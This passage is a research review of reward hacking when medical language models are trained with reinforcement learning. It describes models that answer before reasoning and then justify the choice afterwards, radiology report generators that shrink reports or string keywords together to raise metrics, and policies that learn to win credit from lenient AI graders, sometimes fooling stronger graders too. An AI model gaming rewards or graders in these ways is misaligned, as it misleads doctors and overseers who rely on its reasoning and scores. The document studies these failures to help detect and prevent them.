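Developers usually want to see the reasoning, so they ask for it in a fixed format. Zhang and colleagues told their model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and the letter of its answer between another. They started from a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it on 10,178 medical board exam questions. A response in the wrong format scored −1. A response in the right format scored 0 if the letter was wrong and 1 if it was right.

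At first the model ignored the format. It then followed it with long-winded reasoning, which became more concise. After that the reasoning shrank drastically, and the model began by giving the answer, with a sentence such as "The correct answer is C", and then explaining it. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't have helped to choose it. Later still, the model wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, where it didn't belong, and put little except the answer inside. It eventually moved most of the reasoning back to the right place, but some answers still used these tricks.

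The reward is no higher for an early answer, so it isn't obvious why training favoured one. Zhang and colleagues had not seen this behaviour reported in mathematics or coding, and suspect it arises because the list of options leaves so few possible answers. A model that guesses well can then get the reward without working anything out. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the goal. It does no harm if only the chosen letter matters, but if a doctor is supposed to check the reasoning, the model now supplies a justification for a choice it has already made, with no change in its score.

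The behaviour was hard to remove. When Zhang and colleagues penalized early answers, the model found other wordings that gave the answer away. When they took points off for wrong letters, accuracy fell slightly and early answers became more common. A 7-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The training still worked, in that the first model matched ordinary fine-tuning on the exam it had trained on and beat it by about 8 percentage points on 818 health questions from a different test. A rising test score therefore doesn't rule out gaming, since real improvement and gaming can happen in the same run.

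### Do penalties stop it?

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, set out to fix both tricks with a penalty for each:

total reward = 1.0 × R − 0.5 × P_answer − 0.3 × P_structure

R is 1 for the right letter in the right format, 0 for a wrong letter in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. The published formula gives no value for a right letter in the wrong format, which is the case a format exploit would produce. P_answer comes from a small language model that measures how similar in meaning the reasoning is to stock phrases such as "the answer is definitely". If the similarity score passes a threshold, that score becomes the penalty. P_structure is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning tag.

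Suppose a correctly formatted response reveals its answer early, with a similarity of 0.7. It loses 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 whether or not the letter is right, so it earns 0.65 for a right letter and −0.35 for a wrong one. A response that doesn't reveal its answer early earns 1 or 0, so it earns more on average unless answering early is right at least 35 percentage points more often. A penalty of that size should discourage early answers, as long as the program detects them.

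Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 from another health test.

| Model and test | Violations, training without penalties | Violations, training with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same exam | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other test | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, same exam | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other test | 32% | 36% |

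The improvement for Qwen is large. Llama had ten fewer violations on one test and eight more on the other, and either change could be due to chance. The original Llama model had the lowest violation rate of any model on the exam, 3 percent, so training seems to have introduced violations that the penalties then partly removed.

A bigger problem is that the violation rate comes from the same detectors as the penalties. If a model learns to reword its early answers, as the one in *Med-RLVR* did, the measured rate falls although the behaviour continues. A breakdown of the violations suggests that this is a real concern. Without the penalties, the detector for early answers flagged at most 1 percent of responses, while 13 percent had too much text before the tag. With the penalties, these figures fell to 0 and 2 percent. Nearly all of the measured improvement therefore came from the detector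 that counts words before the tag. The early-answer detector may miss most early answers because it compares the whole reasoning with a short phrase such as "the answer is definitely", and a paragraph that opens with the answer and continues for five more sentences isn't very similar to that phrase.

The available independent judgments are weak evidence. In 150 comparisons, fifteen people chose the penalized Llama model's answer more than five times as often as the original model's. But the original model had received none of the training, so the comparison tests the whole procedure, not the penalty alone. Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked two AI graders to score answers for signs of reward hacking, and the graders' scores had a correlation of zero.

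Penalties can also create new loopholes. Adly and colleagues first penalized Gazal-R1 for very long answers. The average answer fell from 1,428 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 245 before rising to 465, and some of the shorter answers were badly written or seemed to contain invented material. They then switched to a reward that scored right answers higher for being short and wrong answers higher for being long, which was meant to encourage more thought on hard questions. The model could now raise a wrong answer's score by making it longer, and it began to repeat phrases. The team then added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

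Around step 526 of training, Gazal-R1 began putting nearly every word in bold, adding meaningless filler and contradicting itself, but it recovered as training continued. By the end, reinforcement learning had raised its score from 79.3 to 81.6 percent on one exam and from 86.9 to 87.1 on another. On a third, MedMCQA, its score fell from 72.3 to 71.9. Adly and colleagues blame the drop on reward hacking, arguing that training favours long, detailed answers and that MedMCQA tests quick recall. This explanation isn't convincing, because the drop is small enough to be chance and the final version of their reward function gave shorter correct answers more reward.

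### What happens without the options?

A model that has learned to exploit the list of answer options should do much worse without it. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) converted questions from four medical exams into open-ended ones and had an AI model mark the answers. AlphaMed, a medical model trained with multiple-choice rewards, scored 40.5 percent with options and 9.5 percent without them.

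Multiple-choice rewards can evidently produce a model that depends on the options, but they don't have to. Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained a model with multiple-choice rewards, using the same starting model and training questions as AlphaMed, and it scored 39.3 percent with options and 46.3 percent without. AlphaMed reached 24.5 percent on the open questions when the prompt asked it to reason first. The two kinds of test also contain somewhat different questions, since not every exam question can be converted to an open one.

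Much of the progress on exams may come from models learning the answer format. In the same experiments, the starting model got 43.2 percent of the open-ended questions right but only 13.4 percent of the multiple-choice ones, presumably because it knew many of the answers but failed to give them in the required form. Reinforcement learning then added 26 points to its multiple-choice score and only 3 to its open-ended score, so most of the gain probably came from learning the format. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's original Qwen model seems to have had the same problem, since it scored 10 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would get 25.

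Doctors usually consider several diagnoses at once, so Taveekitworachai and colleagues also trained models to write ranked lists. One of their measures, the reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first item is correct, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and so on. Wrong items after the correct one don't lower the score. A model trained on this measure wrote lists of 17 items on average, up from 2.4 before training. When the correct answer was on the list, it was usually near the top, so a doctor would get little from the other 15 suggestions. Taveekitworachai and colleagues treat long lists as a possible sign of gaming, but length isn't proof, because a model trained only to imitate worked multiple-choice answers, with no reward for lists, averaged 142 items when it got stuck repeating itself.

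### Rewarding the reasoning itself

An obvious remedy is to score the reasoning along with the answer. Developers already use GRPO with rubrics that mark whole answers. Adly and colleagues say GRPO can't score reasoning because it only registers whether the final answer is right, but that limit comes from the reward they used.

Adly and colleagues cite a DeepMind comparison in mathematics in which feedback on each step cut reasoning errors from 14.0 to 3.4 percent, with about the same accuracy on final answers. This kind of feedback is harder to give in medicine, because a step in a calculation either follows from the previous one or doesn't, but deciding whether a patient's symptoms make one diagnosis more likely than another takes judgment. If an AI model makes that judgment during training, the reward loses the main advantage of an answer key, which is that a persuasive argument can't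 get a wrong answer marked correct.

The additions to the reward in these medical experiments are more modest. They control the format, length, wording and repetitiveness of the reasoning, but none checks whether the reasoning is true. A false explanation that meets these criteria would still earn full marks if the model picked the right multiple-choice answer.

### How a program scores an X-ray report

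The program has to compare a new radiology report with a radiologist's, because there is no single answer letter to check. Older measures such as BLEU count the word sequences the two reports share. Three newer measures are designed to capture the medical content.

RadGraph-F1 extracts the findings and body parts mentioned in each report, along with the relations between them, and measures the overlap. CheXbert assigns each report a set of labels, 13 for findings such as pneumonia and one for "no finding", and checks whether the two reports get the same labels. Researchers report the result in two ways. Micro-F1 pools all the labels, so common findings dominate, while macro-F1 gives each label equal weight, so rare diseases count as much as common ones. GREEN uses a language model to count the findings on which the two reports agree and the clinically significant errors, such as a false finding,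 a missed one or a wrong location. Its score is

GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

Padding can raise a report's GREEN score, even though GREEN looks the most medical of the three. Suppose a report misses a collapsed lung and makes no other mistake. With three matched findings, it scores 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. If it still omits the collapsed lung but adds six correct remarks about normal bones and a normal heart, it scores 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90.

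An F1 score works differently:

F1 = 2 × matched findings ÷ (findings in the new report + findings in the reference)

Suppose the radiologist listed ten findings. A report with four of them and nothing else scores 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57. A report with twelve findings, six of them correct, scores 12 ÷ 22 = 0.55. The first report scores higher even though it misses six findings and the second misses four. A doctor might prefer either one, depending on whether a missed finding or a false alarm would do more harm to the patient. F1 doesn't measure that harm, so missing a tumour lowers the score as much as missing an old rib fracture.

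Adding a finding raises the expected score only if its chance of matching is greater than half the current score, so leaving out a less likely finding gives a higher expected score. For the four-finding report in the example, this threshold is 0.57 ÷ 2, or about 29 percent. The longer report added eight findings, and only two of them (25 percent) matched, so its score fell.

### Short reports and strings of keywords

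Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when such a score becomes the reward. They used GRPO to train copies of a chest X-ray model that could already write reports, giving each copy a different reward. The rewards included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of individual words, GLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and RadCliQ, which combines several measures and is meant to match radiologists' judgments.

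| Reward | Average length in characters | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert macro-F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 207 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 29.1 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 18.4 | 23.5 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 35.1 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 33.4 | 32.7 |

When RadGraph-F1 was the reward, it rose, but every other measure got worse and reports shrank to less than half their length. A 93-character report has room to say little more than that the lungs are clear, there is no fluid or collapsed lung, and the heart is a normal size. Gundersen and colleagues call the result a strong sign of reward hacking, and it fits the definition that compares a policy with its baseline.

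Oddly, however, the other three rewards all raised RadGraph-F1 by more than training on RadGraph-F1 did. If the model had found a way to maximize its score, training on a different reward should not have produced a higher one. Part of the explanation may be that Gundersen and colleagues trained on a strict version of the measure, called "complete", and tested with a more lenient one, called "partial". Under strict matching, a stock phrase about clear lungs will often match, while a detailed description of an abnormality rarely matches in every respect, so dropping the description can raise the score. The model may also have settled early on short reports and stopped exploring better ones.

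Besides dropping detail, a model can exploit RadGraph-F1 by repeating medical terms without forming sentences. *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) compares two candidate reports for a normal X-ray. The first is readable and agrees with the radiologist but uses some different words, such as "cardiac silhouette" for the heart, and scores 0.50. The second begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" and scores 0.75. RadGraph extracts medical terms and largely ignores grammar, so repeating the radiologist's terms scores higher than paraphrasing them. BLEU correctly scores the readable report higher, at 0.17 against 0.03, because the keyword string contains few normal word sequences.

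The example proves that the loophole exists, but a model won't necessarily find it during training. When Guo, Tahir and Wang used RadGraph-F1 as the reward, their model's other scores rose slightly. Its F1 for disease labels, for example, went from 0.474 to 0.480, compared with 0.506 when they used BLEU. RadGraph-F1 was the less useful reward in this experiment, but it didn't cause the collapse that Gundersen and colleagues saw. This may be because Guo, Tahir and Wang left out reference reports of fewer than 30 tokens, which may have discouraged very short answers, and penalized moving away from the reference model about ten times as heavily as Gundersen and colleagues did.

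They also tried rewarding agreement on disease labels directly, but training collapsed early every time. Changing a single word can flip a label, so the reward varied widely among reports on the same X-ray and gave an unstable signal. BLEU was steadier, and before training it agreed with the label score 76 percent of the time on whether a report was better or worse than its group's average.

BLEU's success here is a little surprising, because counting shared word sequences has a poor reputation as a measure of medical quality. A crude score can evidently work better as a reward than a more medically focused one if it gives a steady signal and is hard to raise by writing fragments.

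### Does mixing several metrics help?

The usual remedy is to reward several metrics at once, in the hope that gaming one will lower the scores on the others. RadCliQ is such a mixture, and in results from Gundersen and colleagues, rewarding it raised every metric, including GREEN, which was not part of the reward. Extra length can't explain the rise in GREEN, because the reports became shorter. But rewarding BERTScore or GLEU alone worked about as well, so the comparison is better evidence against RadGraph-F1 than for mixing metrics.

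Zhang, Malon and colleagues (2025), in *EditGRPO*, show that a reward combining several metrics can fail badly. Their reward was the sum of RadGraph-F1, CheXbert micro-F1 and RaTEScore, which is similar to RadGraph but more tolerant of different wording. When they applied GRPO to a general-purpose model that had not yet learned to write X-ray reports, it tended to report no findings regardless of the image. Its CheXbert macro-F1 was 0.10, compared with 0.33 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on radiologists' reports.

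The three metrics didn't correct for one another's flaws because most X-rays in the training data are normal, so a report of "no finding" scores reasonably well on all three. Once every report in a group says the same thing, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. The model got stuck at a mediocre score, and its reward rose only about half as much as it did with the method Zhang, Malon and colleagues developed to solve the problem.

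In that method, the model first learns from radiologists' reports. During reinforcement learning, a program then makes an edited copy of half the model's reports in each group, replacing a wrong sentence or adding a missing finding from the radiologist's report. The group then contains a worse and a better version of the same report, so the difference in their rewards reflects the correction. The GREEN score, which was not part of the reward, rose from 0.358 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.383, whereas standard GRPO with the same mixture of metrics lowered it to 0.350.

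Mixing metrics in the reward also protects only the qualities those metrics measure. When Zhang, Malon and colleagues left CheXbert out of the reward on a smaller dataset, CheXbert macro-F1 fell from 5.3 to 3.6 percent. When they included CheXbert micro-F1, macro-F1 rose to 6.1 percent. They conclude that the reward should contain the metric developers care about most. That advice is sensible if the metric is the goal, but if the goal is a report that helps the patient, anything the mixture doesn't measure could decline in the same way without anyone noticing. They acknowledge that their metrics may not fully match the judgment of expert radiologists.

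*CARE-X* (Ranjit, Porya and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results, using a mixture of BERTScore, RadGraph and GREEN as the reward. On four sets of X-rays, reinforcement learning improved all three scores, along with RaTEScore, which was not in the reward. Another unrewarded measure, which compares CheXbert's internal representations of the generated and reference reports, rose on three sets and fell from 0.448 to 0.418 on the fourth.

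Ranjit and colleagues also used CRIMSON, a newer metric that was not in the reward. It ignores normal findings, so padding a report with them does not raise the score, and it penalizes errors according to their clinical urgency. Their model beat three competitors on all four sets, scoring 0.236 against 0.170 for the next best on the largest public one. They take this as confirmation that reinforcement learning brought real clinical gains. But they never measured the model's CRIMSON score before reinforcement learning, so the lead could come from earlier training, after which the model already matched or beat the competitors on many measures.

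Even a real gain may not carry over to other hospitals. After reinforcement learning, ChexReason, a chest X-ray model from late 2025, did better on its training benchmark but worse on images from another hospital. The model in *EditGRPO* was trained on reports from one hospital, but its average scores on two outside datasets were 8 and 49 percent higher than with ordinary fine-tuning alone. These averages include the metrics it was trained to raise, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Worse performance at another hospital doesn't prove reward hacking, since shortcut learning would produce the same pattern.

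## What happens when the AI grader misjudges medical answers?

A rubric can cover much more of an answer than the metrics used for radiology reports, but the AI grader that applies it sometimes makes mistakes. Even if a rubric describes a good answer perfectly, a policy can raise its reward by learning to write bad answers that the grader accepts.

### Which mistakes can a policy exploit?

A grader makes a false positive when it credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, and a false negative when it refuses credit for one that the answer meets. Suppose a grader makes each mistake 10 percent of the time, at random. Meeting a criterion then earns 90 percent of its points on average, and missing it earns 10 percent. Better answers still earn more, but the difference shrinks from 100 percent of the points to 80 percent, so the model learns more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and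 Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors, found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

Mistakes that depend on what the answer contains do more damage, because the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems, in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker got 0.6 percent of problems right, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct checker.

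AI graders err mostly by being too lenient, and a simple agreement rate can hide this. *MAM-AI* (2026), which presents a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate graders with physicians on 6,853 judgments from HealthBench. Physicians had marked 77 percent of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them about that often while catching no failures. The lenient graders were nearly perfect on criteria that physicians had marked as met but did badly on those marked as unmet.

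### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the most direct test of how such errors affect training. They first had several candidate graders use rubrics from RubricHub to mark an untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical questions. They compared these marks with the majority vote of a reference panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

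| Grader | Agreement with panel | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

These percentages are shares of all criteria, which makes the false positives look rarer than they are. The untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria by weight, so GPT-4o-mini gave credit for roughly one in seven of the unmet criteria, and Qwen3-30B-A3B for about half.

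Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions, in one run with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and in another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Each run went through the questions five times, and the model wrote 16 answers to each question every time. The grader received the whole rubric at once and gave a verdict and a short explanation for each criterion. A second pair of runs used 19,806 science questions. Within each subject, the two runs differed only in the grader, and the reward never included the panel's marks.

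To measure hacking, the team had the policy answer the same 300 test questions after every 25 training steps. They looked for criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. These new credits represent what the policy has apparently just learned to do. The three panel models then marked the same answers, and a new credit counted as mistaken only if all three rejected it. The result is the exploitation rate:

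exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) ÷ (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel models reject the first, and two of them reject the second. The exploitation rate is 5 ÷ 10, or 50 percent, because the split vote on the second criterion doesn't count. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore regard the measured rates as lower bounds.

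| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score (untrained model: 21.4) | 29.3, at step 200 | 31.9, at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The panel unanimously judged that, by the end of training with the weak grader, nearly two-thirds of what the policy seemed to be learning about medicine was wrong. The rates were higher in science, which is consistent with the grader's errors before training, when it wrongly credited 19.8 percent of the science criteria.

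The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 24.6 percent before training to 37.9 percent at step 250, then slipped to 36.0 percent by step 450. The weak grader's score kept rising almost to the end. The exploitation rate could rise simply because the policy runs out of criteria that it can really learn to meet, so it earns fewer new credits and mistaken ones make up a larger share. But that would not explain why the answers got worse after step 250.

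Results were similar on HealthBench, which used rubrics from outside the training data and another grader, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200. (Mahmoud and colleagues say a quarter, but their published scores give 19 percent.) The policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain. This test is less independent than the panel because GPT-4.1 and both training graders come from OpenAI.

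Larger policies had the same problem. When the team repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate, or the share of new credits that were mistaken, again began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points. This happened even though the larger models gave better answers overall, as shown by their higher scores from the panel. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

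Whether the weak grader's run counts as reward hacking depends on the definition and on how the answers are scored. Between steps 200 and 450, the proxy reward rose while the HealthBench score fell, which fits Skalse and colleagues' definition if HealthBench stands in for the true reward. The HealthBench result doesn't qualify under the definition that compares a policy with its baseline, because the final model still scored higher than the untrained one. However, the final model did worse than the untrained one when AI judges compared whole answers without seeing the rubric.

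Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B. They again used GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the stronger reference. They tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult questions from the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's score for the answers climbed to 72 percent, while Claude's peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent between steps 400 and 600. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected 41.5 percent of the criteria, and the reverse happened for 2.5 percent. Both teams used the same weak grader and the same source of rubrics, so their results don't establish how common the problem is with other graders.

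### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 mistaken credits from the four runs to find out what the graders were getting wrong. GPT-5.4 read each criterion and the graders' explanations, then wrote one sentence explaining why the training grader had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into categories. In the examples below, the criteria come from published medical rubrics, but the answers are invented.

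In 36.0 percent of cases, the grader gave full credit for meeting part of a compound criterion. One rubric covers nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation that mostly affects toddlers. One of its criteria requires an answer to say that the injury becomes much less common after age 5 and very rare after age 7. A lenient grader would give full credit to an answer that says only, "It is much less common after age 5." The missing half would matter to the parent of a nine-year-old with a painful elbow, because a different injury is more likely at that age. The grading prompt allows credit only if an answer meets every part of a criterion, so unclear instructions don't explain this kind of error.

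In another 34.6 percent of the mistakes, the grader gave credit for something the answer never said. The same rubric gives credit for explaining that older children rarely get the injury because the bone hardens and widens and the ligament around it gets stronger. An answer might say only, "Older children rarely get this injury." If the grader fills in the reason itself, it gives credit for an explanation the reader never sees.

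In the remaining 29.4 percent, the grader accepted a related topic or idea in place of the precise claim. For example, one criterion about pregnancy requires the answer to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cells do and so dilutes the blood. An answer might instead say, "Blood volume rises during pregnancy to supply the placenta." This is true and on topic, but it doesn't explain why a pregnant woman's blood count may have dropped without any blood loss.

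The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect basic limits of grading by rubric rather than one model's weaknesses. The stable proportions are only moderate evidence for this, because the categories are broad enough to fit almost any wrongly awarded credit, and GPT-5.4 was explaining verdicts it had helped reach as a member of the panel.

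### Planting a bias on purpose

These experiments leave it unclear which weakness in the grader a policy has found, because a real grader has many and nobody has a full list. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a known weakness. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score:

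biased reward = clean reward + α × bonus

The clean reward is an AI grader's score, from 0 to 1, for the answer against the rubric. The bonus is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the clean reward plus α times the bonus, with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Suppose a good answer has a clean score of 0.7 and lacks the feature, while a poor one scores 0.4 and has it. The poor answer earns a total of 0.9 and the good one 0.7, so GRPO would reinforce the poor one. The policy learns only from the total, but the researchers can track the two parts separately and see when they diverge.

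Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of general instruction-following tasks. In each run, they biased the reward in favour of particular words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed layout. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the biased reward had clearly diverged from the clean one and the favoured feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The thresholds for these two conditions are somewhat arbitrary, so they tried 12 combinations and used the most frequent result.

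| Bias planted in HealthBench training | What the model learned to add | Hacking began | Odds ratio | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | A polite or reassuring closing | Step 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Words | A closing phrase such as "feel free" | Step 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | A closing claim that the answer meets the user's needs | Step 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

In the HealthBench run, the model never adopted the fixed layout. On VerInstruct, hacking began at step 116 for the bias toward certain words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise, and it never began for tone. Hacking could spread quickly once it started: in the HealthBench run with the bias toward certain words, the share of answers containing the planted phrase rose from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps.

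The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training:

odds ratio = (odds of the feature in good answers) ÷ (odds of the feature in other answers)

Wang and colleagues calculated the odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5. A ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers. For example, if 10 of 100 good answers and 18 of 100 others contained self-praise, the ratio would be (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (18 ÷ 82), or about 0.5.

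Within each dataset, biases with a higher ratio took hold sooner. The suggested reason is that training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer. If good answers often end with a friendly sentence, the policy will write more friendly sentences as it learns to write good answers, and each one gives it another chance to receive the bonus. Self-praise was more common in weaker answers, so learning to answer well tended to reduce it.

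The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin, since it rests on six runs. Even the tone bias had a ratio of only 1.02, so the feature was about equally common in good and bad answers. The pattern also doesn't hold across datasets. The word bias on VerInstruct had the highest ratio, 1.09, but hacking began later than it did for the two fastest biases on HealthBench. How often a model shows the feature before training may also matter, because a bonus can't reinforce something the model never writes. Wang and colleagues suggest that models never learned to exploit two of the eight biases because those features were rare.

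The damage to medical answers is easier to establish because a run without the bonus provides a comparison. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and training with the clean reward alone raised this to 47.4. The tone and word biases wiped out most of that gain, and the self-praise bias left the model 6.7 points below its starting score. Self-praise was the slowest bias to take hold and the most harmful, so a grader may be unsafe even if nothing goes wrong in the first few hundred steps.

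The planted bonus was worth half of the highest possible clean score, which is probably more than most real biases. Wang and colleagues also varied the bonus for the HealthBench word bias. Hacking began at step 133 instead of 91 with a smaller bonus (α = 0.3), and at step 70 with a larger one (α = 1.0). A weaker bias delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. The clean reward also comes from an imperfect AI grader, although its scores differed by only 0.095 on average from those that two of the researchers gave by hand. The team used the same runs to test an AI agent that searches training logs for signs of hacking.

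### How far does a stronger grader help?

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader kept the exploitation rate from rising and produced a better final model. However, the panel, which has its own limits, still unanimously rejected between one in seven and one in five of the new medical credits.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with medical experts on about 3,200 judgments of answers by older GPT-4 models, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, scoring 80.2 against their 79.7 to 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. The strong grader's close agreement with the panel may partly reflect tendencies shared by AI graders, and a policy that exploited a shared weakness would raise its scores from both the training grader and the panel.

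Other studies suggest that graders often share weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five graders with physicians on HealthBench replies, and each grader agreed with the physician majority on 70 to 80 percent of criteria. They also tested the graders on essays, dialogues and other tasks. Two of the five were classifiers, which return probabilities without explanations. When a classifier was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its error more than 85 percent of the time, whereas independent graders would have done so about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

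The shared errors tend to be lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four leading models judged whether 50 medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Compared with the stricter clinician, each model was too lenient on 10 to 16 answers and too strict on 1 to 4. Requiring all four models to approve an answer removed about half the lenient errors, but the best single model did about as well alone. If Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is lenient in the same way, it missed some mistaken credits, and the true exploitation rates are higher than those reported.

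Training against a better grader can also teach a policy tricks that fool stronger graders too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which policies hacked graders that didn't reason before judging, regardless of the graders' size. Graders that did reason held up better during training, but the policy learned to write answers that fooled the stronger reference grader as well. When both graders are fooled, their scores agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the hacking.

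Using a stronger grader gets expensive because reinforcement learning involves grading so many answers. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs required about a million graded answers (12,519 questions × 16 answers × 5 passes). Yang and colleagues list GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. If grading one answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, grading a run of this size would cost about $1,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $24,000 with Claude. Because of the cost, Yang and colleagues used Claude only for periodic checks.

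Developers may not have to pay that much. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model than GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel 90.4 percent of the time and had half the false positives of GPT-4o-mini. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, the most accurate grader on HealthBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cost 325 times as much overall as one of the classifiers, and its lead of 2.5 percentage points was not statistically significant. But these comparisons come from grading fixed sets of answers. Gupta and Joshi warn that accuracy before training is a poor guide to how a grader will perform once a policy adapts to it. They cite work by Yan and colleagues in which graders with accuracy of 81 percent or less left a policy worse than when it started, while graders with at least 92 percent improved it. GPT-OSS-20B's 90.4 percent agreement falls between these figures, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy against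 it.

Yang and colleagues kept the cheap grader but changed what it rewards. At every training step they ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of each rubric's criteria, the same ones for every answer to a question so that the scores remained comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time. Ignoring half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent, but GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37.2 percent of criteria, down from 40.4. The best score at any point in training barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.5 percent. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would therefore have worked at least as well, if the developers could recognize the peak without relying on the training grader.

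## Why can an answer meet more of the rubric and be worse?

Even if a grader judged every criterion correctly, a policy trained with it could still learn to write worse answers, because the rubric may leave out things that matter and the scoring formula may let several easy criteria outweigh a vital one.

### Judging the same answers without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical model they had trained with the strong grader. They had the three models of the reference panel compare its answers to 500 questions with the untrained model's. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions. When the same three models were given only the question and the two answers, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4 percent. The panel and the answers were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal must come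 from removing the rubrics.

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions to the judges probably widened the gap. Judges were supposed to score a response that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This is sensible in medicine, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

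The loss was smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but the policy had trained on different criteria and the rubric-free judges never saw HealthBench's. A simpler explanation is that the answers grew less on HealthBench, becoming 1.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

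### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

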